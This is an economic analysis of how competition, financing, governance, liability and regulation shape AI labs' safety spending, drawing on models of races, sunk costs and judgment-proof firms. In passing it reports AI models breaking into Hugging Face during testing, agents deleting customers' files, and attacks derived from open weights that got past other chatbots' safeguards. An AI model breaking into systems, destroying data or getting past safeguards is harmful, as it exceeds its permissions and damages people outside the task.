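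Patches cannot undo some kinds of harm. If a model has already explained how to make a dangerous virus, blocking the next request does not remove that knowledge from the people who have it. An agent can also do damage before its release, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face during testing. Selling first and fixing later is reasonable for a model that writes clumsy emails, but dangerous for abilities that could cause irreversible harm in a single use.

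Incidents can also cause delays, so a lab that saves a week by testing less may lose several weeks if something goes wrong. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach forced his company to pause model training.

### When stopping becomes more expensive

A company with large fixed costs must keep paying them even when it has no sales, which could lead it to neglect safety or to work harder at preventing breakdowns. Catherine Hausman tested which happened at American nuclear plants in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014).

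Beginning in 1999, US utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices, which generally let them recover their costs from customers. The new owners sold electricity at market prices and lost income whenever a reactor stopped. At $50 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $1.2 million in sales each day it is shut down.

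Hausman compared reactors that regulated utilities sold with reactors they kept, before and after the sales. Her measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires, workers' exposure to radiation and serious violations of safety rules. Safety did not get worse at the reactors that were sold, and some measures improved, even though the plants ran more of the time. A likely reason is that good maintenance prevents both accidents and expensive shutdowns.

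The same could happen at AI labs where safety failures interrupt sales. A lab that owes billions for chips has good reason to prevent another withdrawal like Fable 5's. But a nuclear plant earns money while its engineers work to prevent the next breakdown, whereas a lab that holds back a model gives up sales immediately to prevent an incident that may never happen. Nuclear plants also have government inspectors on site who can have a reactor shut down.

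Hausman's data covered fairly common problems. No American reactor melted down during the period she studied, so she could not measure whether the new owners made a disaster more or less likely. Labs could likewise become very good at avoiding failures that interrupt sales every few months while doing too little about those that would happen only once.

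## How competition between labs affects safety spending

Competition can raise or lower a lab's safety spending. A lab may test more carefully because customers can leave after an embarrassing failure, or skip tests because a rival is about to release a better model. Economists and AI researchers have modelled both effects. Their models are easier to follow if we first consider a lab with no rivals.

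### One lab without rivals

A lab that looks only at its own costs will add safety effort until another dollar of effort saves less than a dollar of harm. Let q be the number of requests it serves, n the amount of safety effort and s the price of one unit of effort. Let b be the harm per request that the lab has to pay for when n is 1, and β how fast effort reduces that harm. The lab's total cost is

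> q × b ÷ n^β + s × n

One more unit of effort costs s and reduces harm by about βbq ÷ n^(β+1). The total cost is lowest where these two amounts are equal, which gives

> n* = (βbq ÷ s)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

Suppose a unit of effort is a year of a safety researcher's work and costs $1 million. With one researcher, each request causes 10 cents of harm on average. Suppose also that β is 1, so doubling the effort halves the harm.

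| Requests per year | Researchers | Safety spending | Spending per request | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 | $10 million | 1 cent | $10 million |
| 4 billion | 20 | $20 million | 0.5 cents | $20 million |
| 100 billion | 100 | $100 million | 0.1 cents | $100 million |

When use quadruples, safety spending doubles, so spending per request halves. Cheap serving therefore favours safety work that a lab pays for once, such as testing and safety training, because the lab can spread the cost over more requests. Each request also becomes safer as use grows, but total harm still rises.

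In this formula, spending always grows more slowly than use. Quadrupling use multiplies spending by 1.6 if β is 2 and by 2.5 if β is 0.5.

### Customers that compete with each other

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, adds competition, but mainly among a lab's customers rather than among labs. One provider sells a model to several companies, such as travel agencies that use it to run a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency suffers the damage to its reputation. The companies act in this order:

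1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy it all.

Each competing lab's safety effort follows the same formula as the single lab's, but with the profit a lab loses when its cost per sale rises in place of q. Competition can increase this loss because a lab with higher costs than its rivals loses sales to them, which gives it more reason to prevent accidents. But competition also shrinks every lab's profits, so each has less to protect.

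A lab that makes its chatbot safer takes business from its rivals. The lab gains from this shift but the industry as a whole doesn't, so labs tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. For five labs whose services score 0.5 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (interchangeable), with β again at 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that each lab aims for about 53% more safety effort than would be best for industry profit. That is still about 3% less than would be best for the labs and their customers together.

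The provider, by contrast, does too little safety training, because the training helps all five agencies but the provider collects only the part of the benefit that it can win in bargaining. Suppose the two sides have equal bargaining power, and the benefit to each agency is proportional to the square root of the amount of training data the provider produces. If the agencies pay for serving plus a fixed fee, the provider does only a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry, as long as the agencies still do some safety training of their own.

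When the provider charges per token, it does even less safety training, about 18% of the best amount. A higher token fee raises an agency's cost per sale, and the agency loses business as a result, so each extra dollar the provider gains costs the agency about $1.17. Anthropic is closer to this case, since most of its customers pay by usage. The agencies would all gain by paying the provider for more safety training, but they bargain separately, and each would prefer that the others paid.

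In an appendix, Tsoy sketches a market with several providers, where customers can use a rival's offer to bargain for lower fees. The provider's most profitable amount of safety training stays the same, however, because extra training is worth as much to customers as before. On this view, a price war between labs would reduce their profits without making their models less safe.

That result depends on customers finding it difficult to switch providers. If switching were free, providers would cut prices until none of them earned anything from serving customers, and they would leave the market. Companies that turn to an open-weight model would also generally end up with less safety training in total, because they would have only the training they did themselves.

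The model covers everyday failures such as toxic or wrong answers, but not catastrophic risks. It assumes that customers are alike and that the new technology does not let one of them drive out the rest. It also leaves out any reward for releasing an AI system a month before rivals do, which is the pressure that most affects testing time.

### When each company relies on the other

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied a simpler market, with one provider and one specialist that adapts its model for a particular use. The specialist can add to the provider's safety work but not undo it. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product, and each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, their game has these results:

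| | Safety added by provider | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A weak safety rule that applies only to the specialist makes the product slightly less safe. The provider knows the specialist has to meet the standard anyway, so it leaves all the safety spending to the specialist.

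Stricter rules for both companies double the product's safety and raise both profits. The companies could not get this result just by promising to do more, because once the provider had raised safety to 0.5, the specialist could stop at 0.75 and earn 0.313 instead of 0.250. Laufer and colleagues suggest that some companies may ask for regulation because it holds their partners to an agreement.

Tsoy's model does not produce the backfiring effect. Tsoy attributes the difference to the simple cost function and lack of competition among customers in Laufer and colleagues' model. The danger of weak rules may therefore depend on details of the market. The case for binding commitments is stronger because it assumes only that two companies each benefit from the other's safety work and would each rather do less of their own.

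### A race with one winner

In both models, safety makes a product more profitable. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines the opposite case, in which precautions only slow a team down.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of precautions, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

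Start with the case in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose one of N teams cuts its precautions by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1 in N chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

> s = μ ÷ (e × N), up to a maximum of 1

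More teams mean fewer precautions because each team is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

The next table shows the probability of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas. When μ is 2, the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice the advantage a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
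|---|---|---|
| Nothing about anyone's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

With five teams, reducing enmity (e) to 0.5 lowers the risk from 60% to 20% when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, and from 67% to about 45% when they know their own or everyone's.

Knowing more about rivals can make the race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so its safety level, s, equals its lead divided by e. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.3, s is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Frontier labs know a lot about each other because they publish benchmark scores and can test rivals' products on the day of release. Their leads can also be short. OpenAI caught up with Fable 5 in about a month.

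The race model exaggerates the pressure on labs in one respect, because a lab that comes second can still earn billions of dollars and may regain the lead a few months later. The model fits better if labs believe the first to automate AI research will keep its lead permanently. Anthropic's plan to use AI to improve AI suggests at least one lab takes that possibility seriously.

### Rivalry that raises the cost of competing

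Labs also compete by spending more on research. The economist John Sutton explained how this kind of rivalry can keep an industry in the hands of a few companies. *Technological concentrations* (Times Higher Education, 2000) describes his distinction between exogenous and endogenous sunk costs. Technology determines exogenous costs, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory. Companies choose endogenous costs, such as advertising and research, and can keep raising them to outdo each other.

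A standard model shows why the difference matters. Suppose N identical companies share a market in which customers spend a total of S. In the Cournot model, described earlier, each earns S ÷ N² before sunk costs. If each must pay a sunk cost of F to compete, new companies enter until profits only just cover it:

> N = √(S ÷ F)

A market of $100 billion with a sunk cost of $1 billion has room for ten companies. If the market grows to $400 billion and the sunk cost stays the same, there is room for 20. But if the companies respond to the larger market by spending more on research, raising the sunk cost to $16 billion, there is room for only five.

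Soft drinks are an example. Small local bottlers might have been able to compete if only production costs mattered, but Coca-Cola and Pepsi raised their advertising sharply in the mid-1970s. Their combined market share grew from 54.4% in 1970 to 73.2% in 1995, according to the essay *Coke & Pepsi*. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, tested Sutton's theory across many markets and found support for most of its predictions. In particular, market growth made room for new competitors more slowly where companies competed through advertising or research.

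Frontier labs fit this pattern. OpenAI more than doubled its research spending in 2025 because it had to keep up with its rivals' heavy spending, not because of a physical requirement.

Competition between labs raises spending on capabilities much more reliably than spending on safety, because customers can compare capabilities more easily. They can compare coding scores within hours of a release, but hardly anyone outside a lab can tell whether its model is ten times less likely than a rival's to cause a rare disaster. If customers did choose models for their safety, safety spending could escalate too, since each lab would have to match its rivals' testing, just as Pepsi had to match Coca-Cola's advertising.

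### Where a high margin goes

Anthropic spent all of its gross profit in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development. An 85% gross margin gives a lab money for safety without giving it a reason to spend the money that way.

The margin affects n* only through b, because a lab with a higher margin loses more profit on each sale lost after an incident. Suppose an incident costs a lab $170 million of sales, or 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. The lab would lose about $145 million of profit at an 85% gross margin, compared with about $73 million at OpenAI's 2025 margin of 43%. It therefore has about twice as much reason to prevent the incident at the higher margin.

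A lab whose margin doubles also has twice as much reason to build a better model, since each new customer is worth twice as much. A high margin raises the return on both safety and training. Suppose $100 million of chip time would bring in $150 million if used for training, or save $120 million if used for safety research. A lab with plenty of chips would do both. When chips are scarce, the lab would use them for training, even though the safety research would also have paid for itself.

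### Is it safer to have fewer labs?

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) gives two safety arguments for a concentrated industry. Competition might speed up AI development too much for society to install guardrails in time, and a few developers are easier to monitor than many. The race model supports this view in most cases.

A single company can also weaken other companies' safeguards. After Meta released its Llama model, researchers used the published weights to design attacks that also got past the safety restrictions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. The more labs there are, the more likely one of them will publish something that can be used this way.

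Agreements are also easier to reach and check in a small group, because fewer pairs of rivals need to trust each other. Three labs form three pairs, while ten form 45.

But each lab gains more from a rival's exit when few labs remain. In the $400 billion market above, each of five companies earns $16 billion before sunk costs. If one drops out, the other four earn $25 billion each, a gain of $9 billion. When three companies become two, each survivor's profit rises from $44 billion to $100 billion. A lab that could push out one of its two rivals by releasing early would therefore have about six times as much to gain as a lab that could push out one of four. Customers would also have fewer alternatives after a safety failure, which weakens one of the main commercial reasons to prevent it.

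The race model leaves this out because its prize is the same size however many teams compete. Even in this model, adding teams makes a disaster less likely if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many others. Having fewer labs makes cooperation easier to arrange but does not make the labs want it, so concentration without an enforceable agreement could easily make things worse.

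### Do customers pay for safety?

If customers cared only about price, labs would have little profit to protect. The essay *AI Models Are the New Rebar* bases this argument on how easily customers can switch models. Most providers accept requests in the same format, so a customer can change models by editing two lines of code. The AI company Perplexity says its largest customers use an average of 30 models. In early 2026, Alibaba charged $0.10 per million input tokens for a small model, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $3.00. Alibaba claimed that a closely related model matched Sonnet on some benchmarks.

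Anthropic's revenue grew about 14-fold in the year to the first half of 2026, even though cheaper alternatives were on sale. Its customers were clearly paying for something besides low prices. That could be safety, but better performance on difficult work is a simpler explanation.

Amodei believes that safety helps a company compete, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". His main example is hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers "sometimes" have a similar effect. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

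Even a small gain in sales from a reputation for safety would pay for a lot of testing. A 1% increase in Anthropic's third-quarter sales would add about $145 million in gross profit, 18 times the cost of the $8 million set of tests priced earlier.

One case suggests that customers rarely punish a lab for failures that hurt someone else. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, one of the most serious safety failures at any lab. The breach was widely known, but Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the same quarter. This evidence is only suggestive, because OpenAI might have grown even faster without the breach. A business has a stronger reason to avoid models that leak its data or delete its files, so labs can expect to earn more by preventing those failures.

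Price competition has had a more visible effect. Lower prices cost Anthropic roughly $600 million in the third quarter, enough to pay for that set of tests 75 times. The company was still moving staff to safety work that autumn, which fits Tsoy's prediction that price cuts alone need not reduce safety spending. The reports of shorter testing at OpenAI fit the race model better. Tsoy's prediction and the race model can both be right, because testing remains just as worthwhile when token prices fall. When a rival is about to release a model, however, each extra day of testing puts the lab at a greater disadvantage.

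### Slowing down together

Competition matters most when a lab is deciding whether to delay a release, because a lab that waits alone can lose customers to labs that don't. Suppose two equal labs are each considering holding back a model for six weeks. By the rough figures used earlier, waiting costs each lab $660 million, and a lab that waits alone also loses $1.2 billion of profit to its rival. Assume that each delay, by either lab, saves each lab $400 million in expected losses from incidents, since a disaster at one lab would hurt the whole industry.

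| | Lab B waits | Lab B releases |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A waits | Both gain $140 million | A loses $1.46 billion, B gains $1.6 billion |
| Lab A releases | A gains $1.6 billion, B loses $1.46 billion | No change for either |

When two labs compete, each earns more by releasing a model than by waiting, whatever the other does. So neither waits, although both would be better off if both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used that term in July 2026 to describe the labs' position. An agreement to wait would help only if each lab could verify that the other was complying.

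Anthropic's plan from September 2026 follows this logic closely. Amodei proposed three steps, but Anthropic committed to taking only one on its own, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. He calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and Anthropic loses few sales by taking it. The plan left limits on the pace of progress to coordination among labs in democratic countries and, later, to agreements with authoritarian governments.

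Other labs have taken similar positions. OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that no single lab should decide the pace of AI. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's plan. According to an article in Lawfare, a leading lab has said it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Support of this kind requires nothing of a lab until its rivals accept the offer.

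Anthropic's pauses in November went further than the simple game predicts, because it paused without waiting for other labs. It had plenty of cash and a strong product already on sale, so a short delay was unlikely to ruin it. Amodei also presented the pauses as a demonstration of the rules he wants lawmakers to adopt. If other labs had to follow the same rules, Anthropic would lose less by having gone first. Its longer-term proposals still depend on the rest of the industry.

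A wider agreement faces two obstacles. The first is that labs have few ways to check on each other. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), lab employees complained that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The second is antitrust law. If competitors agree to delay their products, customers have less choice and may pay higher prices, which the law exists to prevent. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that people inside the labs worry that even safety cooperation could attract regulators' attention, and that Anthropic has asked for guidance on what the law allows.

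Critics suspect the labs' motives. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, although they too want a structure for safety talks. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed slowing down. An agreement that froze the labs' current positions would benefit the leader most. An agreement that required all labs to pass the same tests before a release, but let them compete on price, would do less to protect Anthropic's lead.

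## How investors, liability and law affect safety spending

Rivals are only one source of pressure on a lab's safety budget. Suppliers and lenders expect payment on fixed dates, shareholders expect profits, and courts and regulators can make a lab pay for harm it would otherwise ignore.

### Fixed bills and the safety budget

Anthropic has told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its computing commitments. Kahn reports that in the same filing the company says it expects its growth rate to fall over time. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, thinks the company will easily pay its suppliers if sales keep growing exponentially, but could struggle if demand for products such as Claude Code is close to saturation.

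Suppose a lab expects revenue of $50 billion. It owes $35 billion for computing it has committed to buy, and it spends $10 billion on staff and other costs and $1 billion on safety, leaving a profit of $4 billion. If revenue comes in a fifth lower, at $40 billion, the lab loses $6 billion. It can't cut the $35 billion, so managers have to look for savings in the other $11 billion, which includes the safety budget.

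Safety spending is easy to cut because the resulting harm may not appear for years. Malcolm Wardlaw, a finance researcher who studies workplace injuries, told Canadian Occupational Safety in *Debt linked to workplace injuries* that companies short of cash often pay lenders at the expense of "softer claims" whose value is hard to measure or arrives only in the long term.

But closing the whole safety program would save only $1 billion of the $6 billion, and skipping the $8 million set of tests priced earlier would save almost nothing. If a new model would raise sales by 10% at an 85% gross margin, releasing it six weeks early would bring in about $390 million in gross profit, nearly 50 times the cost of those tests. Financial pressure is therefore more likely to shorten testing than to eliminate it.

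### How long the reserves would last

Anthropic is a long way from that position. According to Tully, it held about $122 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, more than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway. In November it sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), and seven companies bought another $26 billion privately. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion of the money.

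Added to the $131.9 billion it held at the end of September, that makes about $249 billion. This would cover its contractual payments until about the spring of 2029, even with no revenue, if it had no other costs. However, $12.5 billion of the new money, which Google and the chip company AMD paid for shares, replaced financing they had already promised.

Large reserves let a lab delay a release without missing a payment to its suppliers. But the lab doesn't have to spend any of that money on safety, and Anthropic plans to use the money for general purposes, including computing. If Anthropic signs more long contracts because it has more cash, its fixed bills will grow along with its reserves.

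### Who can overrule the shareholders

Anthropic's founders and a separate trust control most of the votes that matter. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the arrangement:

| | Votes on general matters | Directors it can elect |
|---|---|---|
| Company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% | Three, because it has a majority of the general vote |
| Holders of ordinary shares | 49.9% | None without the founders' support |
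| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Four |

The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Just after the share sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google owned 13.4%, but they and the seven private buyers hold shares with no vote on general matters. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the founders' extra votes are meant to help protect them from outside shareholders.

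Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. This makes it much harder for a shareholder to win a lawsuit over a costly delay. But the public has little power to demand a delay, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty.

These protections let the people in charge spend on safety, so how much they spend depends on what they want. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic's public-benefit reports describe its efforts rather than their results. He wants the company to publish a second statement covering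 the risks its products pose to everyone else.

Voting control also doesn't protect a lab from its suppliers. Zinner points out that supplier contracts govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. There is no sign that any supplier has used these rights to influence safety decisions, and a supplier would have little reason to try while Anthropic pays on time.

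### What happened in airlines, factories and mines

Other industries offer better evidence on whether financial pressure makes companies less safe. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the finances of 35 large American passenger airlines with their accident and incident rates from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines had more accidents and incidents, and the link was strongest for smaller carriers.

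The result is a correlation, so something else could explain part of it. Bad management, for example, might make an airline both lose money and maintain its planes poorly. Still, airlines resemble labs in having expensive leased capacity and customers who can leave. But a crash kills an airline's own passengers and frightens away others, while an AI-designed virus could harm people who never used the lab's product. A lab might therefore cut safety spending more readily than an airline.

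BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a more complicated pattern in Peter Madsen's later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their target. For every 10% that profits differed from the target, accidents became about 7% less likely. By that estimate, an airline 30% away from its target had about a fifth fewer accidents than one that met it exactly.

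Madsen's explanation is that managers cut corners, perhaps without noticing, when a small saving would let them reach the target. Similarly, Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017) that workers had more injuries at companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at those that missed or comfortably beat them. This risk is new for Anthropic, which has had public shareholders since November and now has analysts' forecasts to meet.

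Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, used several methods to test whether a shortage of money causes injuries or only coincides with them. Injury rates rose with debt and after unexpected falls in cash flow, and fell after unexpected gains. Companies with more injuries were also worth substantially less. Companies short of money were apparently cutting safety even where this hurt their own shareholders.

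Lenders can add to the pressure to cut costs. Many loans include covenants, which are promises such as keeping debt below a set multiple of profit, and a borrower that breaks one gives its lender more say over the business. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplaces became more dangerous after such violations, and attributed the change to cost-cutting that creditors demanded. If a lab missed payments on leased chips, its suppliers could gain similar influence over it.

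The injury studies, like the nuclear plant study described earlier, cover fairly common problems, so they are a better guide to routine failures, such as agents deleting customers' files, than to disasters.

For a fast-growing lab, a study of American metal mines may be more relevant than any of these. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) used changes in world metal prices, which a single mine can't control, to study safety. When prices rose, mines had more money for safety but lost more by slowing production, and injuries and safety violations increased substantially. When a mine's cash flow increased but the value of its metal did not, injuries fell.

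Anthropic experienced both kinds of change in 2026. Its share sale raised cash without making chip time more valuable, which should help safety if labs behave like mines. The second-quarter surge in demand was more like a rise in metal prices, because each hour of chip time spent on tests could have earned more from customers. A lab can therefore neglect safety during a boom even when it has plenty of money.

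### When a company can't pay for the harm it causes

Liability law gives companies a reason to prevent harm by making them pay for it, but a company can't lose more than it owns. Steven Shavell named and analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company worth $1 billion loses the same $1 billion whether it causes $2 billion of harm or $200 billion, so it has no financial reason to take more care to prevent the larger harm. It also has less reason to buy insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses that its victims would otherwise bear.

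A company that cares only about its own costs chooses the safety spending that minimises

> safety spending + chance of disaster × the smaller of (harm, company's assets)

while the best choice for society counts all of the harm.

Suppose a disaster would cause $250 billion of harm. Its chance is 1% a year if a lab spends $100 million on safety, and is inversely proportional to that spending, so $200 million lowers it to 0.5%. One lab rents its chips and buildings and has $10 billion of its own. Another has $10 billion plus $80 billion of chips and buildings that it bought without borrowing.

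| | Most it can lose | Safety spending it chooses | Yearly chance of disaster | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab that rents its plant | $10 billion | $100 million | 1% | $2.5 billion |
| Lab that owns its plant | $90 billion | $300 million | 0.33% | $833 million |
| Best for society | $250 billion | $500 million | 0.2% | $500 million |

The lab that owns its plant spends three times as much on safety as the other lab, though both run the same models and could do the same damage. But if it had borrowed the $80 billion against the plant, its shareholders would again have only $10 billion to lose, and the lender would have first claim on the plant.

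Safety spending also depends on the type of liability. The table assumes strict liability, under which the lab pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. If courts require $500 million of safety spending, the lab that owns its plant will comply, because ignoring the standard would cost it $600 million, half in safety spending and half in expected damages. The lab that rents can ignore the standard for a total of $200 million. In this example, complying is cheaper only if a lab has at least $62.5 billion of assets.

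Anthropic rents most of its plant but has far more to lose than the renting lab in the table. Besides the company's cash, its shareholders could lose a business that investors expected to be worth up to $2 trillion when it listed. That should be enough to make Anthropic take most possible lawsuits seriously. But if a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages for a disaster that killed a million people would be $10 trillion, five times the top expected value.

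The problem also gets worse as a lab gets financially weaker. Shareholders in a lab close to bankruptcy have little to lose, so they could gain from a risky early release that might save the company. If the lab failed anyway, people harmed by the release would share what remained with its other creditors. Suppose a bankrupt lab has $100 billion left and owes $300 billion to suppliers and $100 billion to victims. If all the claims rank equally, the victims get $25 billion.

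### Insurance for a catastrophe

Insurance can solve much of the problem if the law makes it compulsory and insurers can check a lab's precautions. In the example, full cover for the lab that spends $100 million on safety would cost at least $2.5 billion a year. If it spent $500 million, the premium could fall to $500 million, so the lab would save $1.6 billion overall.

Anthropic warned investors that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Insurers can cover thousands of houses against fire because few burn at the same time. But a single AI disaster could produce claims from many countries at once, and insurers have no record of past AI disasters to base prices on.

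The American nuclear industry had the same difficulty. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each reactor site carries private insurance, now $500 million, and all the operators contribute if an accident costs more. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and the law caps the operators' liability at about that amount. A similar pool would give labs a financial reason to watch each other's safety. But a similar cap would bring back the judgment-proof problem for any disaster that cost more, even at labs that could afford to pay the excess.

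### Liability as a marginal cost

Some people argue that the true marginal cost of an AI agent is liability rather than computing. An agent can send a payment or delete a file itself, whereas a user has a chance to notice a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it.

The 100-step agent task described earlier costs about 35 cents in tokens. If one task in 10,000 causes $50,000 of damage, the expected damage is $5 per task, about 14 times the token bill. Faster chips don't reduce the expected damage. A business that sold such tasks and had to pay for the damage would take on a large expected cost with each sale, unlike a software company.

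Checking the agent's work costs money as well. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, founders of a company that builds tools for AI agents, give a formula for the checks on one task that involves *k* agents:

> cost of checking = *b* × *k*^γ + *d* × *q* × *k*²

The first term is the cost of checking each agent separately. If businesses can reuse these checks, γ is less than 1, and doubling the number of agents less than doubles this cost. The second term covers conflicts between agents, and *q* measures how closely their work is connected. Doubling the number of agents quadruples this term, because each pair may need checking. The formula suggests that agents are cheapest to supervise when their work is separate and easy to reverse, and most expensive in jobs such as settling payments.

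A lab pays the $5 only if a law or contract requires it to. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability in contracts, often to about a year's fees, so customers or third parties bear most of the expected damage. European law is shifting some of that burden back to suppliers. From December 9, 2026, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will treat software, including AI, as a product, so people injured by a defective AI system will be able to claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless.

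### What society would pay

Courts can only act after a disaster, and nobody could sue after human extinction. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones estimated how much it would be worth paying to prevent such a disaster. He starts from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from how much people pay to avoid small risks of death. In the United States it is about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to a typical person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, or about 6% of GDP a year if spread over 20 years.

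For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Even allowing for spending that may not work well, he concludes that at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified even if people care nothing about future generations. For the United States, this is more than $300 billion a year, about 16 times OpenAI's research and development expense in 2025.

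Jones's estimate depends heavily on assumptions nobody can check. The risk might be much lower than 1%, and spending is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk. Few researchers know how to do this work, so a sudden $300 billion would probably achieve far less per dollar than the first billion. The estimate is a reason to look for useful safety work on a much larger scale, but labs could not spend that much well next year.

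Even so, society would gain about 1,700 times as much as a $2 trillion company from the same reduction in extinction risk. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so spending $300 billion would be worthwhile for them if it reduced the chance of extinction by 0.009 percentage points. The company would need a reduction of 15 percentage points if it counted only its own losses. The safety-effort formula from the previous section has the same limitation, since it includes only the harm a lab has to pay for. A lab's leaders may care about survival for other reasons, but neither its financial interests nor the courts can close a gap this large.

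### What the laws require

California, New York and the European Union use the amount of training computation to decide which developers must follow their rules on catastrophic risks. The California and New York laws add a revenue test for their strictest duties.

| | California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
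| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Training computation | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue test | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year | None |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the model and report incidents |
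| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are tiny for a frontier lab. Anthropic brings in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. Delaying an important model by one day costs it $15.7 million by the rough estimate used earlier, so a lab that cared only about money would rather pay a $1 million fine than wait a day. The state laws probably work mainly through publicity, since a lab that breaks its own published safety rules gives reporters, customers and injured people's lawyers something to use against it.

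The European fine is large enough to affect whether a lab skips required work. Three percent of $68 billion is about $2 billion. If skipping six weeks of the work would earn a lab $660 million, the fine makes skipping unprofitable when the chance of being caught and fined in full is above about one in three. Regulators would need inspectors who can tell whether a lab did the work.

### Matching rules to costs

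Each kind of rule adds a different kind of cost, so its effect depends on the lab.

| Rule | How the cost grows | Labs it burdens most | Harms it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory tests | With each new model | Small labs | Dangers that testers can find before release |
| Fines based on revenue | With sales | Labs with low margins | Broken rules that inspectors can detect |
| Liability | With harm | Labs with large assets | Frequent harm with a clear cause |
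| Waiting periods | With each day of delay | Labs with popular new models and chips already under contract | Dangers that take time to find, when rivals are racing to release |

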